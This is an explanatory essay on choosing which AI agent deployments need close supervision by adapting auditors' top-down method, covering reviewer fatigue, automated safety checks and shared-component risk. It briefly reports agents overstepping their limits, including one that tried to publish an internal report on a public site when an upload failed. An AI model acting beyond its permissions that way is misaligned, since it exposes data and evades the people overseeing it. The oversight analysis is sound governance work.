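# Deciding which AI deployments need heavy oversight by tracing paths to serious harm

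## Why must organisations choose which AI agents to watch closely?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, with limited human direction between steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and move data between systems. Some of these agents could do serious damage but many could not, and supervising them all closely would cost too much. Organisations therefore have to decide which agents to supervise closely, a decision called scoping. One way to scope is to start from the outcomes that must not happen and work back to the agents that could cause them, much as financial auditors start from a company's accounts and work back to the systems that supply the figures.

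### Agents and deployments

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop that sets agents apart from chatbots. The agent plans its next step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats the process. Software around the model turns its output into actions, and may also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees. The loop means that a language model can send an email or delete a file itself, as well as give bad advice.

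A deployment is one agent in one setting, with its task, permissions, data and connected systems. The same model can be used in many deployments, and some are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a hospital uses a model to edit its staff newsletter, with access only to the newsletter files. The worst likely result is a badly worded sentence. If the hospital gives the same model access to patient records and an email account, one wrong action could expose thousands of people's medical histories.

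The same action can be harmless or harmful depending on its target. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, gives the example of an agent sending code to an online repository, which is routine if the repository is the team's private one but a leak if it is public. Anthropic also grades harm from 0 to 10. Given the permissions, one coding agent could overwrite a scratch file (0), delete rows from a live production database (7) or leak a company's entire source code (10).

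A deployment's assigned task is a poor guide to what it might do, because agents sometimes go beyond their tasks. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site before an automated check stopped it. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the research firm EMA. Anyone judging a deployment therefore has to consider what it can access as well as what its owner asked it to do.

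### What close supervision costs

Heavy oversight means costly, close supervision. Its main forms are human approval of actions, continuous monitoring, independent testing and restricted permissions.

Careful human approval takes time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's work contained planted defects that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Approval also causes delay. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5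 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to longer queues, since the reviewers were commenting less than before. Manual approval may also reduce output. Among Anthropic's business customers, users who let an automated check replace manual approvals ship about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive to begin with.

Continuous monitoring is cheaper when software does it. Anthropic's automated check examines each action for the cost of a few extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. Human monitoring takes more effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Only 20% kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

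Anthropic's own programme gives an idea of the scale of independent testing. Before changing the default in one product, the company spent several months on tests, paid more than a thousand testers, ran a two-week pilot with the safety firm Apollo Research and commissioned a third party to make 720 simulated attacks on each model. That much testing is affordable for a product with a huge number of users, but not for an agent that sorts one department's invoices. Test results also go out of date. Anthropic notes that a rival product in its comparison was updated the week before publication, which could change the results.

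Restricting an agent's permissions is easy, but it prevents the agent from doing some of its work. IT-Online quotes Max Goss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that many organisations resort to blocking or restricting agents and that this "is not a long-term solution".

These costs would hardly matter to an organisation with three agents, but recent surveys have found much higher averages. Salesforce, which sells agent software, surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and found an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of them working in isolation. Jitterbit (2026), another software vendor, found an average of 28, and its respondents expected to have 40 by the end of the year. Gartner (2026) predicts that the average global Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. These figures depend on what respondents call an agent. In ChapsVision's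 *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report* (2026), 51% of respondents said they had agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed what ChapsVision considers a true agent.

The difficulty remains even if the forecast is far too high, as it may well be. At 10.8 minutes each, a person who did nothing else for eight hours could complete about 44 small reviews like those in the programming experiment. One such review a day for each of 28 agents would take five hours. An organisation with 150,000 agents would need some 3,400 full-time reviewers, and one with 15,000 would need 340. One review a day is also a very low assumption, since Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer, sort requests by risk and, when the load exceeds the maximum, slow the agents down, pause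 them or add reviewers.

Only 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for their AI agents, according to Gartner. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI can act on its own.

### How well people review what agents do

The time estimates above assume careful review. Much actual review is not careful, which is the main reason an organisation cannot solve the problem by having a person review every agent's work.

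Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. To test how people respond to a dangerous request, the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and because Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

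Still, researchers with no product to promote have found much the same thing. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, even though the instructions had warned them that passing the automatic checks did not guarantee correct code. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have checked enough. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each of those groups had only six or seven people.

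Habit seems to weaken human review over months as well as within a session. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' submissions in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Some of this change would be reasonable if the agents' code improved, which it may have; Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. However, they point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most were also the ones whose comments fell most.

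The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little evidence that people are more careful where more is at stake. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. So did developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the association between knowing of problems and approving without close review remained after an adjustment for how much and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

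Requests for user approval are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of those cases, the user had switched the requests off rather than answer hundreds in a session. In others, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged it.

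One comparison suggests that people review more carefully when they have fewer, weightier decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Anthropic's agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The gap overstates the difference in care, because users can reject a plan over taste as well as safety. But it fits with the rest of the evidence, and it gives organisations a reason beyond saving money to choose which agents to watch closely, because each needless request uses up attention that people will need for dangerous ones.

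### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains after. If an agent would attempt 100 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, those attempts are the inherent risk. About 86 would go through if the only safeguard were approval by human reviewers like the paid testers, compared with about 11 under the automated check. Even with the automated check, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

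An organisation that decides which agents need heavy oversight by looking only at residual risk is assuming that its safeguards work. An agent that needs approval for every action looks low-risk on paper, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. The paper proposes checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject requests, and whether they notice faulty proposals that testers insert and prevent from taking effect. Until the organisation has this evidence, it is safer to start from inherent risk.

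### Two ways to be wrong

In scoping, an organisation can leave a deployment that could cause serious harm under light oversight (a missed case, or false negative), or apply heavy oversight to a harmless one.

Watching a harmless deployment and failing to watch a dangerous one rarely cost the same. In an invented example, heavy oversight costs $20,000 a year per deployment, and one dangerous deployment has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, as much as heavy oversight of 25 deployments. If oversight prevented the loss entirely, the organisation could watch 24 harmless deployments along with the dangerous one and break even. If it prevented only half the loss, the break-even point would fall to about 12 deployments in all. This calculation leaves out the strain on reviewers' attention, which is a reason not to watch too many deployments.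 It also leaves out losses that the organisation could not survive or that fall on other people, which are a reason to watch more.

### Starting from the list or from the outcome

Bottom-up scoping starts from a list of all systems and rates each one. Top-down scoping starts from the outcomes that matter and works down to the systems that could cause them. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same deployments.

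An online shop might have two agents, one that issues refunds and one that formats a weekly sales report and posts it on a public web page. A manager who goes down the list will probably rate the refund agent as high risk, because it handles money, and the report agent as low risk, because formatting is routine work. Suppose the manager instead starts with an outcome, the publication of customers' card details, and asks which agents can both read those details and make something public. The refund agent can do neither. The report agent needs watching for this outcome, because it reads from the main customer database, through an account that somebody set up in a hurry, and publishes every week. The refund agent may still contribute to some other outcome, such as a large fraud, which the manager would have to trace separately.

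A careful bottom-up rating could also have flagged the report agent if the form had asked about data access and publishing together. Starting from the outcome makes the manager look for that combination, but it misses paths to outcomes that nobody thought to name.

Where harms are small and frequent, the choice between close and light supervision matters less, because mistakes soon come to light. An agent that wrongly gives away $5,000 a month will show up in the accounts, and the organisation can then supervise it more closely. But a deployment with a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without incident. Until the loss happens, its record will look the same as a harmless deployment's, so a manager who rates agents by their record will have no reason to supervise it more closely.

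## How do financial auditors decide what to examine?

A large company records millions of transactions a year, far more than its auditors can check. Auditors of large US listed companies must also judge those companies' controls, which are the procedures that prevent or detect errors and fraud in the accounts. For example, a control might require a second person to approve every payment above $50,000. There are too many controls to test them all, so auditors start from the published accounts and work down to the controls those accounts most depend on.

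The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors. Its *AS 2201* sets the rules for auditing controls together with the accounts and tells auditors to use a top-down approach.

### What the auditor is looking for

A misstatement is a figure or note in the accounts that is wrong or missing. It is material if people who rely on the accounts might reasonably make a different economic decision because of it. This test appears in guidance from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board. Auditors turn the test into an amount of money before they plan their work.

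A hypothetical company sells $800 million of kitchen equipment to restaurants each year, and its auditor has set materiality at $10 million. An error of $30,000 in the sales figure would not change anyone's decision to invest, but an error of $30 million might. Readers may care about much smaller errors in some figures, such as payments to directors, and the auditor then sets a lower limit for those.

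When auditing controls, the auditor looks for material weaknesses. A material weakness is a fault in one or more controls that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the company will fail to prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. For example, if a clerk could invent a $20 million sale without anyone noticing, the company has a material weakness even if all its clerks are honest and this year's accounts are correct. The auditor does not have to search for less serious faults, but must assess any they find, because several small faults can add up to a material weakness.

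The meaning of "reasonable possibility" comes from an older accounting rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, quotes the rule in *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004). The rule classifies future events as probable, reasonably possible or remote, where remote means that the chance is slight. A reasonable possibility is therefore any chance that is more than slight. Auditors do not have to put a percentage on it, which makes the test easier to use, but two auditors may disagree about whether a 5% chance is slight.

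### Working down to the controls

The auditor begins with the financial statements as a whole and considers what could make them seriously wrong. At the kitchen-equipment company, managers earn bonuses for meeting sales targets, and sales have grown much faster than those of competitors. Both facts are reasons to look closely at sales.

The auditor next considers entity-level controls, which operate across the whole company and vary in precision. A board that takes honesty seriously makes fraud less likely everywhere, but an auditor could not rely on that alone to stop a $10 million error in sales. Internal auditors who check whether each warehouse follows its procedures give more direct assurance, so the external auditor may test the warehouses' own controls less. If head office compares recorded sales with customers' payments every month, closely enough to notice a $10 million gap, AS 2201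 lets the auditor test that control and skip others that address the same risk. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the release that introduced the present rules, notes that some commenters on the draft thought controls this precise were uncommon.

The auditor then picks out the significant accounts. An account is a line in the financial statements, such as sales revenue, inventory or unpaid bills. It is significant if there is a reasonable possibility that it contains a misstatement that is material, either alone or combined with others. The auditor considers complexity, exposure to fraud and changes since the previous year as well as size. A small balance can be misleading, because a company normally cannot overstate an account by more than the recorded amount but can understate it by much more. For example, an account showing $2 million of unpaid bills may look minor only because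 somebody left out another $25 million.

Revenue is significant at the example company. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a standard on assessing risk, also tells auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how any company records revenue.

For each significant account, the auditor considers which assertions could be wrong. An assertion is a claim that managers make, explicitly or implicitly, when they publish a figure. For example, managers who report sales of $800 million are claiming, among other things, that those sales took place. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which covers audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories.

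| Assertion | What managers claim | How it could be false at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Assets and debts exist, and recorded transactions took place | A salesperson enters an order that no restaurant placed |
| Completeness | The accounts include everything they should | A clerk leaves out a supplier's bills |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are appropriate | The company records ovens at full price after agreeing a discount |
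| Rights and obligations | The company has rights to its assets and owes its recorded debts | The company counts ovens that it is only storing for a manufacturer |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify and describe items properly | The company reports the sale of a warehouse as ordinary sales |

An assertion is relevant if there is a reasonable possibility that it contains a misstatement large enough to make the accounts materially wrong. Occurrence, the claim that the recorded sales took place, is relevant to this company's revenue because managers with sales targets have a reason to invent sales. The auditor now has one claim to check, which is a much smaller job than checking everything about revenue.

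AS 2201 suggests that auditors look for the likely sources of a misstatement by asking themselves "what could go wrong?" within the account. A salesperson might enter a false order. A clerk might bill a restaurant for goods that never left the warehouse. A manager short of the annual target might record January's sales in December.

An auditor can only think of such things by knowing how the company works, and the PCAOB says a walkthrough is often the most effective way to learn this. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its start to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the company's staff. For example, the auditor might follow a restaurant's order for six ovens through the credit check, the warehouse, the invoice and the ledger. At each important point, the auditor asks staff what the procedure requires. The questions should go beyond the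 one order. If the auditor asks what happens when a shipping record is missing, the billing clerk may explain that a supervisor can type one in by hand. Nobody needed to do this for the six ovens, but someone could use it to record a false sale.

The auditor also uses the walkthrough to identify the computer systems behind the figures. The billing program matters because it supplies data for the revenue figure, but the auditor can ignore the program for booking meeting rooms unless someone could use it to reach the accounts.

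Suppose the billing program issues an invoice only if it finds a matching shipping record. This automated control protects against invented sales only while the program and the records are reliable. A programmer could switch the check off, and anyone with access to the database could add a false shipment. Auditors therefore examine general IT controls, which cover changes to programs, access to them and the day-to-day operation of the computers. A general IT control, such as a rule about who may edit the billing program, does not check sales, but many automated controls may depend on it. AS 2110 lists the recording of non-existent transactions among the possible results of unauthorised access, and warns of particular risks where several users share a database.

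Effective general IT controls can also save auditors work. With them in place, an auditor who confirms that an automated control has not changed since its last test may rely on that test without repeating it, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. Auditors still have to renew the test from time to time, partly because the data can change even when the program does not. For example, a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts will stop working once staff enter negative ones.

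Finally, the auditor chooses which controls to test. For the occurrence of sales, these might be the automated match with shipping records and a weekly review of the records that supervisors typed in by hand. If the two together address the risk, the auditor doesn't need to test a third control that does the same job. The auditor tests whether each control would work if staff followed it, and whether they do follow it. Asking staff provides the weakest evidence and is never enough on its own. Watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself provide progressively stronger evidence.

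The auditor also examines the sales directly, for example by obtaining evidence of delivery and checking whether sales just before and after the end of the year were recorded in the right period (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). Even if the auditor finds no errors, they still have to test the controls, because perhaps nobody tried to enter a false order that year.

### Why controls do not count at first

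Under AS 2201, auditors identify significant accounts and relevant assertions by inherent risk, "without regard to the effect of controls". If the auditor of the kitchen-equipment company took the billing program's automated match into account at this stage, invented sales would look unlikely, so the auditor would not examine whether the recorded sales occurred. Nobody would then test the match, even though it was the only reason for considering that risk low.

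Controls affect later decisions. The auditor may take into account controls that the audit will test when judging how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. Good controls can reduce the auditor's other work on sales, but they cannot take sales out of the audit. This makes the method more expensive for well-run companies, which have to show each year that their controls still work, although a good history can justify lighter tests.

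### Leaving out parts of the company

If a company has many warehouses, branches or subsidiaries, the auditor may not need to visit them all. AS 2201 lets the auditor leave out business units that present no reasonable possibility, either alone or together with others, of a material misstatement in the accounts of the whole company.

Suppose the kitchen-equipment company has six units, and the auditor estimates the largest reasonably possible misstatement in each. Materiality is still $10 million.

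| Unit | Largest reasonably possible misstatement |
|---|---|
| National sales division | $45 million |
| North warehouse | $4 million |
| East warehouse | $4 million |
| West warehouse | $4 million |
| Two showrooms | $0.3 million each |

Only the national sales division could by itself misstate the accounts by more than $10 million. But the three warehouses together could misstate them by $12 million, so the auditor cannot leave out all three. If the auditor examines the North warehouse as well as the sales division, the units left out could misstate the accounts by $8.6 million. That is below materiality, but it leaves only $1.4 million for errors the auditor misses in the units examined. Examining the East warehouse too would reduce the total left out to $4.6 million.

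Adding the figures up this way assumes that the errors happen together and in the same direction. How likely that is depends on their cause. Suppose each of the three warehouses has a 10% chance of overstating its sales by $4 million. The total would exceed $10 million only if all three did so, since two would reach only $8 million. If the errors would be unrelated mistakes by three clerks, the chance of all three happening is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which an auditor would probably call remote. If they would all come from one fault in a shared billing program, the chance is 10%. An auditor who assessed each warehouse separately would find the same 10% chance of a $4 million error in both cases and could not tell the cases apart.

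The PCAOB does not require a calculation like this. In lower-risk units, the auditor may first consider whether tests of entity-level controls provide enough evidence. The rule for business units also lacks the phrase "without regard to the effect of controls", so it seems to give auditors more freedom to count safeguards when excluding a unit than when excluding an account.

### Aggregation risk in group audits

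Many countries outside the United States base their auditing rules on those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, covers groups, which are organisations whose accounts combine those of several subsidiaries, branches or divisions. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023. A component is a part of the group that the auditor treats as one unit when planning the audit.

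ISA 600 calls the problem with the three warehouses aggregation risk, which is the probability that the errors auditors miss and those the company leaves uncorrected add up to more than materiality. This risk tends to grow with the number of components that auditors examine separately.

ISA 600 deals with this risk by requiring the auditors of each component to work to a smaller limit than the group's. Auditors already plan their work around an amount below materiality, called performance materiality, which leaves room for errors they miss. Suppose materiality for the group is $10 million and performance materiality is $7.5 million. If the auditors at each of the three warehouses also worked to $7.5 million, each team might miss an error of $6 million, for a total of $18 million. If each team worked to $3 million instead, three errors just under that limit would add up to less than $9 million.

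Auditors use judgement to set the limits. According to the AUASB, whose standard follows the international one, a group with many components ordinarily needs lower limits, while a component that makes up most of a group can have a limit close to the group's own. The components' limits may add up to more than the group's limit. This is reasonable if errors in different components are unlikely to coincide, but much less so if the errors would have a common cause.

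When components share a system, the auditor can sometimes test it once for all of them. The AUASB gives the example of a shared service centre, an office that processes transactions for several parts of a group. If the centre handles every unit's transactions the same way, the auditor may test its controls as a whole. One set of tests on the shared billing program could cover all three warehouses if they all use it the same way.

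The revised standard also abolished the category of "significant component". Auditors used to divide the parts of a group into significant and non-significant components, and gave most of their attention to the significant ones. *Auditing groups* (2025), guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes this as one of the most fundamental changes in the standard's history. Auditors now start from the risks to the group's accounts and decide where to do the work each risk calls for. A small subsidiary may need attention because it faces a large legal claim, while a bigger one may need work on only a few figures.

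Some respondents to the draft had doubts. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022), a staff paper on the 83 responses, reports a view that focusing on significant components would still suit some groups. Respondents also feared that auditors would make widely differing choices without a defined structure, and that a central team working without local auditors might overlook risks in large, complex groups. They asked for more help with groups that have many components that are individually insignificant but significant together.

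The IAASB responded by adding a section on planning and giving more weight to the role of local auditors, but it left the choice of components to the auditor's judgement, with size as one consideration. The worry about consistency is fair, since a fixed category is easier to apply and for someone else to check. But an auditor who sorted components one at a time by size would still need an extra step to notice the three warehouses.

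### How complaints about cost changed the US standard

The US method used to be more rigid. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to report on their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on them. The PCAOB adopted its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in March 2004. That standard already required auditors to identify significant accounts and relevant assertions, but it also required a walkthrough of every major class of transactions within each significant process.

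After inspecting audit firms, holding public meetings and reviewing outside studies, the PCAOB concluded that the new audits had improved financial reporting but that their costs were "greater than expected". It also thought auditors sometimes did more than an effective audit required. It proposed a replacement standard in December 2006, received 175 comment letters and adopted Auditing Standard No. 5 in 2007. Conrad Hewitt, then chief accountant of the SEC, expected the new standard to remove "unnecessary, expensive and inefficient procedures". The PCAOB later renumbered it AS 2201.

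The new standard made walkthroughs optional. The PCAOB believed that auditors had performed some of them to satisfy the rule without achieving the procedure's purpose. Auditors still have to understand how transactions flow through the company and where errors could arise, but they can choose how to find out.

The PCAOB also reworded its threshold for a material weakness. Standard No. 2 had set it at "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement, and No. 5 changed this to a "reasonable possibility". The two phrases mean the same thing, but some auditors and companies had taken the old one to include much less likely events, so they may have judged faults more strictly than the board intended.

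To save effort, the PCAOB's draft standard told auditors to test "only those controls that are important" to their conclusion. Respondents pointed out that an auditor who tested even one control too many would break the rules. The PCAOB agreed that its standards should not set a maximum amount of work, and it removed the sentence.

The PCAOB wanted auditors to concentrate on risk partly because of cost. It also argued, from experience with Standard No. 2, that auditors who paid too little attention to risk could overlook the areas where a material misstatement was most likely. Several respondents objected that auditors had often failed when they tried to base financial statement audits on risk. The board kept the approach but promised to look for ways to improve its standards on assessing risk, and in 2010 it adopted the risk assessment standard now called AS 2110.

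## How can the auditors' method be rewritten for AI agents?

Auditors start from financial statements, which already exist and follow a layout largely set by accounting rules. An organisation with AI agents has no equivalent document, so it first has to write a short list of outcomes that must not happen. After that, each step of the audit has a fairly close counterpart. The table gives examples from a hypothetical hospital that uses agents in its wards, pharmacy and offices.

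| Audit term | Counterpart for AI agents | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | A short list of unacceptable outcomes | A wrong medicine or dose kills or permanently injures a patient |
| Materiality | Harm threshold | One death or permanent injury |
| Significant accounts | Assets and processes through which the outcome would come | Patient records, prescribing and dispensing |
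| Relevant assertions | Safety claims | The pharmacy dispenses the medicine and dose that the doctor ordered |
| Systems that feed the accounts | Agents, credentials and data that can affect a safety claim | The agent that updates the medicine catalogue, its password and the catalogue |
| General IT controls | Controls over shared components | Rules on who may change agents' permissions or install a new model |

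The hospital's outcome is narrow on purpose, because "harm to patients" would bring in almost every agent in the hospital, and nobody could say what to check. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech on agents in accounting, rejects "AI in payables" as too broad for the same reason. It recommends naming the claim about payments that an agent could make false.

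The harm threshold is the size of harm above which an outcome counts as serious. It differs from materiality, which rises with a company's size, because a death is just as serious in a large hospital as in a small one. Where harm can be measured, as with money lost or records exposed, the hospital can set a figure and, like an auditor, add up smaller events that might happen together.

The rule about inherent risk applies unchanged to AI agents. If a doctor approves every repeat prescription that an agent prepares, the hospital still treats the agent as able to cause a wrong prescription. It treats the doctor's approval as a safeguard to test.

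### Three safety claims for one outcome

A safety claim is a statement that must stay true to prevent a serious outcome. Auditors have five ready-made categories of assertion, and the PCAOB lets them use others that cover the same risks, but the hospital has to write its own safety claims.

| Safety claim | How it could become false | Agents that could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's record lists all their allergies and current medicines | An agent merges the records of two patients with the same name, or leaves an allergy out of a summary | The agent that removes duplicate records; the agent that files letters from family doctors |
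| Every medicine order comes from someone entitled to prescribe | An agent renews a prescription without approval, or gives a receptionist's account a doctor's permissions | The repeat-prescription agent; the IT help-desk agent |
| The pharmacy dispenses the medicine and dose that the doctor ordered | The catalogue lists a 10 mg tablet as 1 mg, so a patient gets ten times the dose | The purchasing agent that copies suppliers' product lists into the catalogue; the coding agent that maintains the pharmacy's software |

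A manager rating the hospital's agents one by one would probably flag the repeat-prescription agent. The help-desk and purchasing agents look like office tools, so the manager might notice them only after asking what could make the second and third claims false. A scheduling agent that cancels duplicate appointments cannot affect any of the three claims, so for this outcome the hospital can leave it under light oversight.

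One way to check a set of claims is to suppose they are all true and ask whether the outcome could still happen. Here it could, because a doctor with an accurate record might order a dangerous dose and the pharmacy would dispense exactly that. The hospital needs a fourth claim, that the ordered dose is safe for the patient, so the analysis now includes an agent that answers doctors' questions about dosage.

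Claims should describe the patients, medicines and records rather than the safeguards. Suppose the hospital had written "a pharmacist checks every order" instead of the third claim. The purchasing agent can't stop the pharmacist from checking, so the agent would have seemed harmless, even though the pharmacist checks orders against the catalogue that the agent edits.

A claim can also cover the combined effect of several agents. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed, possibly invented, technology company with agents in four business systems. When one agent closed a sale, others recorded the revenue, bought outside services to fulfil the contract and raised the salesperson's commission. Each agent had approved permissions and passed every access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in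 which the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal. Nobody reviewing one system at a time could have seen the problem. A reviewer who started from the claim that commission never exceeds the margin on a deal would have had to examine all four agents together.

### Shared components

A shared component is something many deployments depend on, such as a model, a credential store, a plug-in or a supplier. A fault in one could make several safety claims false at once, much as a fault in a shared billing program could misstate sales at several warehouses.

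The accounting firm BDO thinks the existing types of general IT control are enough if auditors apply them more widely. In BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, controls over access, program changes, operations and development extend to models, the data pipelines that supply them and the orchestration software that coordinates agents. Many US companies judge their controls using a framework from COSO, a group of five accounting and finance bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) also recommends version histories and approvals for prompts, the written instructions that guide a model, because editing a prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as editing a program.

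The account each agent uses needs particular care. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) advises companies to find out whether each agent has its own user ID or runs through a shared account. If the hospital's scheduling agent uses an account that can also edit patient records, it can affect the first safety claim after all, regardless of its instructions. The hospital could watch the agent closely or, with less effort, give it a separate account that can edit only appointments.

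KPMG notes that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it, while people in a team provide some check on one another because they think differently. If all the hospital's agents use one model, a bad update could affect patient records, prescriptions and the catalogue on the same day. Uniqus recommends keeping a map of such dependencies and having a tested fallback for the most important work. Some components also belong to suppliers, and KPMG warns that the suppliers' audit reports may not cover the risks that agents add.

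### How accountants bring agents into scope

Accountants already scope agents for one outcome, seriously wrong accounts, but they have no detailed rules to follow. In June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said the pace of change made it hard to write anything prescriptive (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). The association Financial Executives International (FEI) argues in *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* that companies lack established ways to scope AI for these audits. FEI sells a framework for doing so, and most other advice comes from firms that also sell help.

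Uniqus Consultech has the widest test for inclusion. An agent comes into scope if it does any of the following:

- performs or supports a control
- produces information that a control relies on
- starts, authorises or records a transaction
- changes reference data, such as suppliers' bank details
- can affect a significant account or disclosure in some other way

This test can cover agents in purchasing, sales or payroll as well as accounting. For example, an agent that updates suppliers' contact details may never work on the accounts, but if it can also change their bank account numbers, it could redirect a large payment to a criminal.

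Uniqus tells companies to work down from the accounts, as auditors do, and then find the agents involved. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise links each in-scope use of AI to business processes, relevant assertions and key controls. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, advised auditors to establish early how far a company's financial reporting relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

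COSO's paper uses "reliance" more narrowly, to mean that managers use an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to invoices. If a manager approves the entries after seeing only the system's matches, the company is relying on AI and needs the same standard of evidence as for any other control. If someone repeats the matching, even for only a sample, COSO does not count this as reliance and accepts less evidence about the AI. BDO says general IT controls can matter in both cases, but much more when there is reliance.

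This makes sense in an audit, because the auditor can test the person's repeated matching instead. It would be a poor way to choose which agents to watch for serious harm, because an agent can leak records or delete a database even if nobody relies on its output. Under the test, human checking also counts before anyone has shown that it works, and experiments with reviewers of agents' work give good reason to doubt that it does. For safety, what an agent can affect is a better trigger for oversight than whether anyone relies on it.

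Other advice is closer to bottom-up scoping. *AI for ICFR*, which Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) wrote for the accounting firm Crowe, sorts uses of AI into three tiers by their effect on the accounts, the judgement involved, the degree of automation and the reliability of the data. Estimates of asset values go in the top tier, where a person approves each output before use. Extracting data from documents goes in the bottom tier, with periodic checks. But COSO warns that weak controls over data extraction let bad data into every later process. An extraction agent that supplies the figures for a large estimate could cause the same error as the agent that makes the estimate. Elggren and colleagues do tell companies to consider their own circumstances, and tracing each estimate back to its data would reveal this dependence.

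Most chief accounting officers now organise their oversight of AI by risk tier, according to KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026). External auditors ask companies whether AI is involved in financial reporting, sometimes every quarter. Many companies struggle to answer because they do not know about all the AI their staff use. They still keep AI largely out of the preparation of financial statements, so accountants have little experience of how well any of these tests would work for agents at the centre of the process.

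### Harms have no complete list

A company's accounts form a closed set, so an auditor can go through every line of the financial statements and give a reason for examining it or leaving it out. Bookkeepers record each transaction in at least two accounts, and the totals must balance, so an entry on one side alone leaves a visible difference. If a clerk leaves out a bill altogether, the books still balance, but the auditor knows that the missing bill belongs under unpaid bills.

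No such set exists for harms. The hospital's managers might list wrong medicines, leaked records and failed equipment. They might never consider that the scheduling agent could mistake cancer patients' follow-up scans for duplicates and cancel them. The agent would then be a missed case, even though the managers had correctly traced the paths to wrong medicines.

This weakens the method's first step, on which every later step depends. Only partial adjustments exist, such as drawing on other organisations' incidents and checking a sample of excluded deployments. It also helps to keep a register of all agents, as Uniqus recommends, with the reasons for excluding some. If the entry for the scheduling agent reads "cannot affect medicines", a nurse who sees it may think of the scans.

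### Many harms have no cap

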